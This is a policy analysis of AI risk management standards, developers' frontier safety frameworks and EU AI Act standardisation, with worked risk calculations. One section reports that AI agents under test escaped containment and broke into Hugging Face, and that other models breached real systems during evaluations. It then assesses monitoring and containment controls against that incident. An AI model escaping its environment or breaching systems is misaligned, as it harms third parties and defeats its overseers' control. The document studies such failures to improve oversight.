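NIST's newer work on incidents comes closer to covering loss of control. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, released in October 2026, for cases where AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on incidents from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and plans to update existing guidance. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies must now use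 instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title doesn't mean that the report covers only systems more capable than people.

In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues used the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 and the 2023 editions of ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001. Analysts should recheck each document's edition before relying on any of these results, particularly for the NIST framework.

### The argument that a general process is enough

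It may seem unfair to mark down ISO 31000 for not mentioning biological weapons, since it doesn't mention fires or floods either. The argument for a general process has five steps:

1. The process can handle any risk, whatever its cause.
2. A company that follows the process will identify its significant risks, including new ones.
3. The company will compare each risk with its criteria and treat the risks it can't accept.
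4. Catastrophic risks are so severe that they will exceed any sensible criteria.
5. The company will therefore deal with catastrophic risks, even if the document doesn't name them.

NIST similarly describes its framework as designed to address new risks as they emerge. This approach also has a practical appeal, because a committee can take years to agree on a list of dangers, and AI may have changed by then.

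A general risk management process doesn't oblige a company to look for a danger that the standard doesn't name. Suppose a developer's risk register covers data leaks, biased answers and power cuts, but not biological misuse. An assessor can check that the developer held its workshops and recorded the results. If the assessor objects that biological misuse is missing, the developer can reply that it considered the risks it thought significant. If the standard named biological misuse, the developer would have to test for it or explain why it didn't apply.

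In practice, Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. This omission can matter even when guidance is voluntary. Barrett and colleagues expect that insurers and courts may treat reasonable use of NIST's framework as evidence of due care. Colorado's original AI law, since repealed and replaced, went further by recognising the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, according to Dhiman. If a company could rely on such a document without having looked for the worst risks, it might gain legal protection while the public remained exposed to those risks.

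A standard can name a few dangers as a minimum and also require developers to search for others. Defenders of standards that name none can reply that a company might check only the listed dangers. NIST's profile, for example, lists 12 areas but doesn't cover loss of control. Defenders can add that any serious frontier developer already knows about biological misuse. These are good reasons not to rely on a list alone, but a required minimum would burden careful developers little and give assessors something to enforce against careless ones.

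A company that judges risks by its own criteria may accept a catastrophic risk to outsiders even after identifying it. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use its model in an attack that kills 100,000 people. A safeguard costing €20 million a year would prevent this. The company is worth €5 billion and can't lose more than that, while society counts each death as a loss of €3 million.

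expected loss to the company = 1/10,000 × €5 billion = €500,000 a year

expected loss to society = 1/10,000 × 100,000 × €3 million = €30 million a year

The developer will reject the safeguard if its criteria include only its own losses, but will pay for it if they include losses to everyone. A more severe attack doesn't change this decision, because the company's loss is the same whether the attack kills 100,000 people or ten million. The fourth step of the argument therefore fails for a company that counts only its own losses.

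Defenders of these documents have a fairly good case for NIST's framework, which tells users to consider society and the planet. Their case is weaker for ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an impact assessment but no particular response to it. ISO 31000 lets a company include public safety in its objectives or leave it out. Defenders can also argue that elected lawmakers, not a standards committee, should decide how much risk the public must bear. That division of work is reasonable, but where no law sets a limit, the company still chooses it. An analyst should report the limit as missing even if the standards committee wasn't the right body to set it.

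**Missing past frequencies.** Companies often estimate a risk from how often something has gone wrong before. NIST mentions past uses of similar AI systems and public incident reports in Map 5.1, its action on likelihood. This works for common errors but not for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. If each year carries the same independent probability p of an attack, the chance of n years without one is:

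(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest value of p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a record is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

Five years without an attack are therefore compatible with a probability as high as 45% a year. In the example above, the safeguard is worth its cost to society if the probability is above 1 in 15,000, and showing that it was lower would take about 45,000 years without an attack. A developer wanting to avoid the cost could choose a figure of 1 in 20,000, and nobody could refute it using the record of past incidents. The record would be a poor guide anyway if the new model could do things that earlier models couldn't.

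One reply is that a general process doesn't have to rely on past frequencies. NIST's Map 5.1 also allows outside feedback and "other data", which could include tests of what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should document risks they can't measure, and NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show whether it is high or low. Ziosi and colleagues also cite proposals to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI.

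If a new edition of ISO/IEC 23894 named loss of control, a developer would know to look for it but still might not know how to measure it. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems caused by a lack of scientific agreement from those where companies don't follow an accepted practice. A clearer requirement can help with the second kind, but research has to come first where nobody knows how to measure the danger.

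The general-process argument shows only that these documents allow a company to manage catastrophic risks, but an analyst looking for gaps needs to know whether a company that follows them will do so. The most serious weakness is in identifying risks, because a developer won't apply even strict criteria to a danger it hasn't looked for.

### Early proposals to address catastrophic risks

In a 2021 concept paper that preceded the framework, NIST mentioned catastrophic risks to society, the combined risk from unlikely but very harmful effects, and the need to align increasingly powerful AI. Chaudhari, in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that unlikely disasters should be central to the framework.

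Barrett and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this general concern into draft guidance in 2022, assuming that NIST might lack the resources to write it. They required the guidance to be clear, affordable, compatible with companies' existing risk management, and auditable, at least through documents. They also wanted people to still be able to use it properly ten years later. They put subjects that didn't meet these conditions on a list for later versions.

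One draft by Barrett and colleagues adapted a scale for rating harm from NIST's earlier guide to risk assessment. It changed the scale's references to the nation to "Nation or society as a whole" and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. This would help with two of the problems above, since a company using the scale would have a list of factors to look for and would have to count harm to outsiders.

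After NIST released the framework in January 2023, Barrett and colleagues revised their paper. They welcomed the framework's attention to society-scale risks, but found that it still described catastrophic risk as a challenge more than it gave detailed guidance on it. Later documents have addressed several of the paper's proposals, some only partly.

| Proposal | Later NIST work | What is still missing |
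|---|---|---|
| Identify unintended uses and misuses | The framework's Map function looks beyond intended use; the 2024 profile describes misuse for weapons and cyberattacks | A duty to list misuse scenarios |
| Include catastrophic-risk factors in assessments | The framework covers effects on society and recommends stopping when catastrophic risks are present | A definition of "catastrophic" to apply when deciding whether to stop |
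| Report risk factors and incidents | The 2026 work on incidents covers misuse and unintended actions | Binding duties, since the 2026 practices are voluntary |
| Write a profile for general-purpose AI | The 2024 profile covers generative AI | Speculative risks from future systems |
| Measure the potential for recursive improvement | None of the profile's 12 areas covers it | A method for measuring it and a point at which to act |

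The overlap doesn't prove that NIST acted on the Berkeley proposals. A 2023 presidential order required NIST to write the generative AI profile, and the incident work followed the 2025 Action Plan. Researchers at Berkeley later wrote their own profile for general-purpose AI.

Recursive improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, is closely related to automated AI research. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues placed it among their ideas for later versions, not in the guidance they considered ready. An analyst who includes automated AI research in the list should look for a requirement to measure how much of this research AI systems do, and for a point at which the developer must slow down or add safeguards.

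## Comparing risk management standards with developers' safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers have written their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for dangers that the general standards don't name. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five of these frameworks with international risk management standards. The team came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, SaferAI (an AI risk management organisation), the AI Standards Hub and other bodies. They found that the frameworks offer concrete measures but leave out much of the reasoning behind them, while the standards have a mature structure but contain little that is specific to frontier AI.

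### What the comparison covered

The frameworks were the 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers chose them because they were among the most established, not because they were the best. The main standards were ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC Guide 51, with ISO 14971 on medical devices as an example from another field.

The researchers did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because risk management is only one part of it. This kept the comparison focused, but it makes the gap on reporting look larger than it is, because ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on reporting concerns inside the company. The comparison also concentrates on ISO and IEC documents, so it does not credit the standards with NIST's advice to stop development when catastrophic risks are present.

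The researchers gave no scores and worked from published frameworks. They point out that a developer may do more internally than its framework describes. A gap therefore shows only what a developer has not promised in public.

### The management system

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and give oversight bodies the job of supervising that work. Developers' safety frameworks are more specific about who does what. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether certain safeguards are sufficient, and they share plans with the board and a separate governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

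The standards stress that risk management needs enough staff and money, but most frameworks say little about either. This makes some disputes hard for outsiders to settle. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denied. If OpenAI's framework had promised a minimum level of staffing, outsiders would have had a specific commitment to check.

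The frameworks go further than the standards on reporting and outside testing. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have channels for reporting breaches of their rules, and Microsoft's also covers serious incidents. OpenAI provides for outside organisations to evaluate its models and stress-test its safeguards. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address incident reporting, and risk management standards rarely include such outside testing. But the developers keep considerable discretion over what they publish and when they involve outsiders.

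### Risk criteria

When a company sets its risk criteria under the standards, it decides how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to keep measurements consistent, and how to treat combinations of risks. It also has to define the context, which is hard for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues suggest starting with uses inside the company, where it knows the context.

Most frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Unlike ISO 31000, these give a developer a definite point at which to act. But developers seldom explain why they put a threshold where they did. Anthropic explained more than most, saying it had loosely modelled its safety levels on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Even so, it was unclear whether a given level represented the same amount of risk in biology as in automated AI research.

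Other industries state acceptable risk in numbers. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ISO 31000 contains no such figures either, so it would be unfair to criticize only the AI frameworks for lacking them.

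### Identifying risks

ISO 31000 describes how to search for risks but doesn't list any, while developers' frameworks list a few risks and give little guidance on finding others. OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The requirement that a risk be measurable is a weak point, since nobody has a good measure for some forms of loss of control.

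The frameworks mention useful techniques, such as threat modelling (working out how someone could use a model to cause harm) and red-teaming (attacking the model to find its weaknesses). But they often leave the purpose of these techniques unclear. A red team testing whether it can get past a known safeguard, for example, may never look for dangers the developer hasn't thought of.

Some frameworks also consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. In the 2026 paper *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a steady rise in total risk if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if a developer accepts each new model that is at most 20% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases could be about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) as high as at the start.

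### Analysis, evaluation and treatment

The standards recommend analysing a risk by combining several techniques, checking how well existing safeguards work, and estimating the risk's likelihood and severity. The frameworks rely mainly on model evaluations, which test what a model can do. They rarely explain how a test result translates into a level of risk or how the developer combines results from different methods.

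Developers' frameworks have practical ideas that general standards lack. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and tests in more depth if it finds them, which saves effort on less worrying models. Google tries to test models with tools that users may add later, since a model that seems harmless on its own may be more capable with them.

At the next stage, risk evaluation, the frameworks are useful because they state decisions plainly. Meta's thresholds lead to one of three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. Guide 51 calls for evaluating the risk both before and after applying safeguards, which few frameworks include. Microsoft does this, and it helps to separate the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. The standards also require a record of the evaluation, while the frameworks rarely describe what information the decision-makers considered.

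For treating risks, the frameworks name measures suited to frontier AI, including filters against misuse and staged release. The standards require a company to justify its choice of measures, plan how to apply them, check that they work and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Guide 51 also ranks measures by reliability, with safer design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users.

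OpenAI is one of the few developers to explain how it selects safeguards and judges whether they are sufficient. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises stronger requirements for deciding when it has sufficiently reduced a risk. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs. OpenAI might therefore approve a safeguard whether it stops 90% of attacks or 99%.

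### From a capability to a level of risk

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows the central gap because it describes what a model can do, but not how likely an attack is or how much harm it would cause. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

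Getting from one to the other takes assumptions about attackers, safeguards and damage. Suppose that a risk criterion allows at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use the model to cause more than €500 million in damage. The following numbers are invented:

- n = 40 criminal groups try to misuse the model each year.
- a = 10% of them get past its safeguards.
- s = 25% of the groups with access carry out a successful attack.
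- d = 2% of successful attacks cause more than €500 million in damage.

If the groups succeed or fail independently and each makes one attempt:

chance per group = a × s × d = 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0005

chance of at least one such attack = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰ ≈ 2.0%

The model fails the criterion. The table changes one assumption at a time but keeps the model's capability the same.

| Case | Groups | Get past safeguards | Yearly chance of a very damaging attack | Meets the 1% criterion? |
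|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10% | 2.0% | No |
| Fewer attackers | 10 | 10% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Better safeguards | 40 | 4% | 0.8% | Yes |
| All the groups obtain an unprotected copy | 40 | 100% | 18% | No |

A capability threshold gives the same result in all four cases, although the risk in the last is more than 30 times that in the second. The threshold may still trigger the right safeguards, but without a risk model the developer can't know how strong the safeguards need to be.

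The result also depends on whether the groups' chances are independent. Suppose instead that each year there is a 10% chance of someone publishing a method that gets all 40 groups past the safeguards. The chance of at least one very damaging attack remains close to 2%, but the chance of two or more in the same year rises about ninefold, from 0.02% to 0.17%. A developer that tracks only the chance of at least one attack would miss this increase.

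Estimating marginal risk also requires an assumption about how often the groups with access would have succeeded without the model. If that rate is 5%, the model adds 20 percentage points to their success rate. Using 20% instead of 25% for s lowers the result to 1.6%.

A good argument for keeping capability thresholds is that outsiders can test what a model can do, but can rarely check how many criminals will try to misuse it. If plausible values for n range from 10 to 400, the yearly chance ranges from 0.5% to 18%, and a developer eager to release its model could choose the low end. It makes sense to keep the threshold as a trigger and also require the developer to publish the assumptions that connect it with risk.

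Recent proposals still start from capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared standards requiring companies to prove that their safeguards work before a model passes a set limit. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It is also less directly related to harm than a test of hacking ability, so a developer would need even more assumptions to estimate risk from it.

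### SaferAI's attempt to join the two

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect capabilities, safeguards and risk. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity of harm over a period. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. One example allows no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

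The developer then chooses key risk indicators, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and key control indicators, which measure how well safeguards work. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in damage below 1%.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. In the criminal groups example, the largest share of groups that may get past the safeguards is approximately:

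a = 0.01 ÷ (n × s × d) = 0.01 ÷ (40 × 0.02 × s) = 0.0125 ÷ s

If groups with access succeed 25% of the time, at most 5% of groups may get past the safeguards. If a more capable model raises their success rate to 50%, the limit falls to 2.5%. A developer that can't meet the new limit must pause development until it can.

Experts would supply many of the estimates. For example, they might judge which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. A test built from such tasks would be more clearly connected to harm than an ordinary benchmark.

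The framework also fills several gaps in the developers' documents. It requires developers to search for unknown risks with outside red teams, whose findings they may not suppress. It separates the managers who make risk decisions from the chief risk officer who challenges them, and adds independent audits. Most of the preparation happens before the final training run, when there is less pressure to meet a release date.

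Its main weakness is that the necessary science is incomplete. Campos and colleagues admit that existing methods can't rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. They also say that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a process that could give strong assurance that a highly capable language model was safe. They propose that regulators set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers set and publish their own until then. The public might still find a developer's published tolerance unacceptable.

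Campos also worked on the Oxford comparison, which cites his framework several times. The two papers therefore don't independently confirm each other's criticisms of developers.

### Problems that neither kind of document solves

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists 39 questions that standards and developers' practices leave unresolved. Nearly half arise because frontier AI doesn't fit established risk management. About a third concern poor application of accepted practice, and most of the rest reflect a lack of scientific agreement.

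| Stage | Open problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 | Tying risk criteria to harm; comparing risks when developers use different baselines |
| Identification | 5 | Finding events without precedent; judging safeguards that have no long record of use |
| Analysis | 11 | Predicting real harm from capability tests; giving outside testers enough access |
| Evaluation | 4 | Judging several risks together; controlling the use of models inside the company |
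| Mitigation | 9 | Making safeguards last; turning incident reports into corrections |

The number of problems listed for each stage doesn't show which stage is weakest. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage may have a short list because people understand it too poorly to describe its problems.

Frameworks deserve only qualified credit for outside testing, because the developer often chooses and pays the tester, sets the scope and may be able to block publication of bad results. Testers who see only a model's outputs also tend to miss risks that deeper access would reveal. A framework that promises outside tests should state who chooses the testers, what they can examine and whether they can publish.

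Judging each risk separately can also hide the total risk. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe in each of four areas. Each risk might meet its own criterion, but if the areas are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. SaferAI's framework partly addresses this by treating the risk tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among capabilities. It leaves open how to add financial losses from a cyberattack to deaths from a biological attack.

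The open problems in mitigation matter because a safeguard may work in a test and fail later. For example, a developer can use machine unlearning to suppress a model's dangerous knowledge, but an attacker may recover that knowledge by training the model further. The developer would then have based its decision to release the model on a reduction in risk that didn't last.

Safety cases are also disputed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can bring together test results, safeguards and assumptions that the frameworks leave scattered. However, it can't rule out dangers its writers didn't consider, so it may give false confidence about a fast-changing technology.

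### Changes to the frameworks

Some of the comparison's findings describe documents that have since been replaced. The comparison used the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite moved away from such firm commitments.

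Other parts of the policy moved closer to the Oxford group's recommendations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports, their publication and redaction, and external review, including how to select reviewers and what access they get. An updated comparison would therefore probably show better provisions for outside scrutiny but a weaker link between thresholds and required action.

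In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same name as Microsoft's. The OpenAI document follows the order of a risk management standard, from identifying and analysing risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. It also has sections on outside experts, responsibilities and incident reporting. The headings close some of the structural gaps, but they don't show whether OpenAI derives its risk tiers from likelihood and severity. Anyone using the comparison to judge Google, Meta or Microsoft would also need to check for newer versions of their frameworks.

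### A test on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

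The Oxford comparison appeared before the incident. The next table shows what each document would have called for if OpenAI had followed it. This test is this report's own and was made with hindsight.

| Precaution or report | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | SaferAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider an escape during testing | Only through a general search for risks | Only through a general search for hazards | Yes, as a form of loss of control that can occur before release |
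| Check that the isolation works | Yes, as part of checking existing controls | Yes, by evaluating risk again after adding protection | Yes, against a containment target, with an outside audit |
| Monitor during the test | General monitoring and review | No specific rule for AI agents | Continuous monitoring of risks and safeguards |
| Report the incident outside the company | Communication in general, with no explicit incident rule | No explicit incident rule | Yes, for example to an industry body or regulator |

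None of these documents bound OpenAI. The two ISO documents are guidance, Guide 51 is advice for people who write standards, and SaferAI's framework is a proposal. Even a company that followed ISO 31000 could have recorded "isolated test environment" as a control without testing it against agents this capable. SaferAI's framework would have given an assessor more to check, but only if OpenAI had chosen a suitable containment target.

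*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI's framework already covered risks from misaligned models during internal deployment, but considers the planned safeguards inadequate. Any framework based on capability thresholds also has a timing problem, because a capable model can cause harm while the developer is testing whether it has crossed a threshold. It would be safer to assume that a new model has crossed the next threshold until the results are in, and to isolate and monitor it accordingly.

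The clearest basis for reporting the break-in was OpenAI's framework of May 2026, whose section on critical safety incidents includes external reporting. The framework required a report only if the break-in met the definition of such an incident. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July. It also says that it worked with two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). No explicit rule in the ISO documents compared would have required either step.

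OpenAI's later changes fit Guide 51's order of measures fairly well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, which is close to a safer design. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to escape the isolated environment, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It has also introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

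Some of these precautions are expensive. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required. A developer that counts only its own losses might refuse to pay for that extra computing.

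## What was done about the gaps for high-risk AI systems

The JRC found gaps in the standards for high-risk AI systems under a law that already had a start date. JTC 21 could adopt international standards despite their faults, try to have them amended, or write European ones. The Commission could write technical rules itself, and the EU's legislators could postpone the law's duties. By late 2026 the EU had tried all of these except having the Commission write the rules.

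### The choices

Adopting an international standard is the quickest choice. The committee only has to vote on a finished text, and companies can use the same standard in Europe and abroad. JTC 21 treated adoption as the default. In its August 2024 project list, which appeared in ETUC's newsletter, the committee said it used international work wherever possible to limit divergence and speed up delivery. Adoption works well for subjects such as terminology (JTC 21 adopted the ISO/IEC standard on AI terms in 2023), but it doesn't help where an international standard has the wrong goal.

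Amending an international standard can add missing content while keeping a single text worldwide. For example, ISO/IEC members have approved an amendment that extends the terminology standard to generative AI. But countries outside the EU have little reason to rewrite ISO/IEC 23894 or 42001 around European product safety law.

A European standard can use the Act's own definition of risk, and its drafters can match each clause with an article of the Act. Writing one takes longer and needs more experts, and companies that sell worldwide may have to follow two standards on the same subject.

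The Commission can also adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request or miss its deadline, or if their standards don't comply with the request or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. A gap analysis could help show that one of the last two conditions is met. Like other EU laws, common specifications are free to read.

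In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it wasn't planning any common specifications. It preferred standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. Guidance is quicker to write but gives no presumption of conformity.

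Common specifications might not have been much faster. Smith, listed as editor of the quality management standard in JTC 21's 2024 project list, says the EU is asking for standards in areas that have no state of the art. Commission officials would have had no more to draw on in those areas than the committee did.

Postponing the duties gives people more time to work on the other remedies, but does not itself close any gap. It also makes the people whom the Act protects wait longer for its protections.

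### JTC 21's decision to write its own standards

In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of the specific European context, according to ETUC's newsletter. By September the committee had also approved projects for European standards on quality management and conformity assessment. According to the same newsletter, much of this "homegrown" work was meant to fill gaps between the AI Act and ISO's existing or forthcoming documents.

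The project list shows how the choice varied by subject. For logging, ISO/IEC led the work and JTC 21 developed the standard in parallel. For risk management, JTC 21 replaced an earlier checklist project with a full standard. It set up three groups to study terminology, the acceptability of risk, and links with existing risk frameworks. The JRC had found the Act and the ISO documents furthest apart on the first two.

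In the list, JTC 21 noted that the Commission would not harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 and that the committee still had to decide whether Europe needed to adopt it. The quality management standard that became EN 18286 was to build on ISO/IEC 42001 and several other international standards.

JTC 21 therefore kept international standards where they fitted and wrote its own mainly where the Act's different purpose mattered.

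### The renewed request and the checks on drafts

The European Ombudsman notes that the Commission made its first standardisation request in May 2023, when legislators were still negotiating the Act. The committee therefore began work from a draft law that could change. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final law. CEN and CENELEC now have to report every six months on their progress and on how they involve small companies and societal groups.

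The Commission also began examining the drafts much earlier than usual. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials, including JRC staff, reviewed every draft standard for the Act. The Commission says they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards relate to one another. For many other EU laws, outside consultants check draft standards, and the Commission says serious faults often emerged only when a standard came up for citation. For the Act, it decided to rely on its own staff, with support from the JRC.

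By the end of 2025 the Commission had promised to check every requested standard before its public enquiry. According to ETUC, the Commission checked the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements that the draft needed before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafters began rewriting it. Finding a gap at that stage is much better than after publication, but the rewriting took more time when the committee was already late.

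In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of already active experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

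To finish the risk management standard sooner, its working group set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. Faster drafting can thus make a standard less complete. For example, an employer that uses the standard for its CV-sorting tool may follow a sound process but, without a catalogue, overlook applicants whose CVs have gaps because they cared for a child or were ill.

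### Where the standards stood in late 2026

The table pairs the gaps the JRC found with the standards meant to fill them. The stages for December 2025 come from ETUC, and the status "under development" comes from the European Parliament's timeline of October 2026.

| Gap named by the JRC | European standard meant to fill it | Stage in December 2025 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management aimed at the organisation's objectives | AI risk management | Drafters dealing with more than 400 requests for reconsideration | Under development |
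| Quality management with a different goal from the Act's | EN 18286 | In public enquiry | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| Data measures not tied to risks to people | Two standards, on datasets and on bias | First working drafts not yet ready | Under development |
| No minimum content for logs | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry planned for January 2026 | Draft, with a national edition dated 1 July |
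| Transparency and human oversight | Originally also prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry planned for January 2026 | Under development; no longer in the title of prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness requirements for all high-risk systems | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 | Under development |
| Attacks specific to AI | prEN 18282 | Drafters rewriting it after the Commission's check | Draft, with a national edition dated 1 July |
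| General assessment rules not adapted to AI | Conformity assessment framework | First full draft expected that month | Under development |

The dates of the two national editions come from iTeh Standards' listings of the Slovenian versions, *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). National bodies normally issue such drafts for the public enquiry, so both drafts had probably reached that stage by July.

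In December 2025, the title of prEN 18229-1 included logging, transparency and human oversight, but the July edition is called simply "Logging". JTC 21 may have moved the other two subjects to a separate document. Any 2025 mapping that lists prEN 18229-1 under Articles 13 and 14 needs checking before it is used.

The gap for Article 17 is the only one in the table with a finished legal remedy, the standard EN 18286. The law firm Arthur Cox writes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that providers who implement the standard will have a presumption of conformity with that article. Providers still lack cited standards for the requirements on the AI system itself, such as those on training data and accuracy.

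### The postponement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties for high-risk AI systems to the availability of standards and other support. According to ETUC, the intent was that companies would have to comply only once these were in place. Providers would not have had to comply without standards, but a slow standards committee could have delayed the law.

Legislators instead chose fixed dates, the first of which is 2 December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons, attribute the postponement to the late arrival of both harmonised standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. It also warns companies not to plan on a further extension, because the dates no longer depend on the standards.

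EN 18286 gives a rough idea of whether the extra time is enough. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the Commission cited it 265 days later, on 14 October. At that pace, a draft would have to finish its enquiry by about 12 March 2027 to be cited by 2 December 2027. If the enquiry on the cybersecurity draft began in July 2026 and lasted about 12 weeks, the Commission would cite the standard around June 2027. Providers would then have less than six months to apply it, compared with more than 13 months for EN 18286.

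Skipping the formal vote could shorten this timetable, and another round of rewriting could lengthen it. One example is also a weak basis for a forecast. Still, the calculation suggests the standards that had not reached enquiry by late 2026 could easily arrive too late to help with the first deadline.

The delay exempts some systems for as long as they remain in use, as well as giving their providers 16 more months. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. If a company starts selling a CV-sorting tool to private employers in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the high-risk duties won't apply to the tool, even in 2030. Under the original date of 2 August 2026, they would have applied from the first sale.

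### How far the gap analyses caused these decisions

By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined joint development and had noted that ISO/IEC 42001 would not be harmonised. The JRC's brief appeared in October 2024, so it can't have caused either decision. The JRC's 2023 analysis of the work plan, which had already found ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 insufficient for Article 9, came early enough to have influenced them.

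The JRC could also influence the committee in ways other than publishing. The European Commission says JRC staff helped to monitor JTC 21's work as an institutional stakeholder. The committee's 2024 project list contains small but direct evidence of this. JTC 21 had considered a separate document on setting accuracy thresholds but decided to cover the subject in the trustworthiness standard, with a note that its scope and depth had to be aligned with the Commission and the JRC. In a later brief, the JRC asked for criteria for choosing such thresholds.

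In February 2025, the Commission objected to the drafts' level of detail and the interplay between them. These objections also resemble the JRC's list of qualities for a usable standard, which include being precise and fitting together with other standards. According to BSI, JTC 21 was responding to a request from the Commission with its technical report on how the standards fit together.

The resemblance could also come from the checklist used in the February review, which CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for harmonised standards in general. It already required clear requirements, reproducible tests, and a focus on the product instead of the company, so reviewers who had never read the JRC's work might have raised many of the same objections. The JRC is also part of the Commission and took part in the review, so the agreement between its work and the review isn't independent confirmation.

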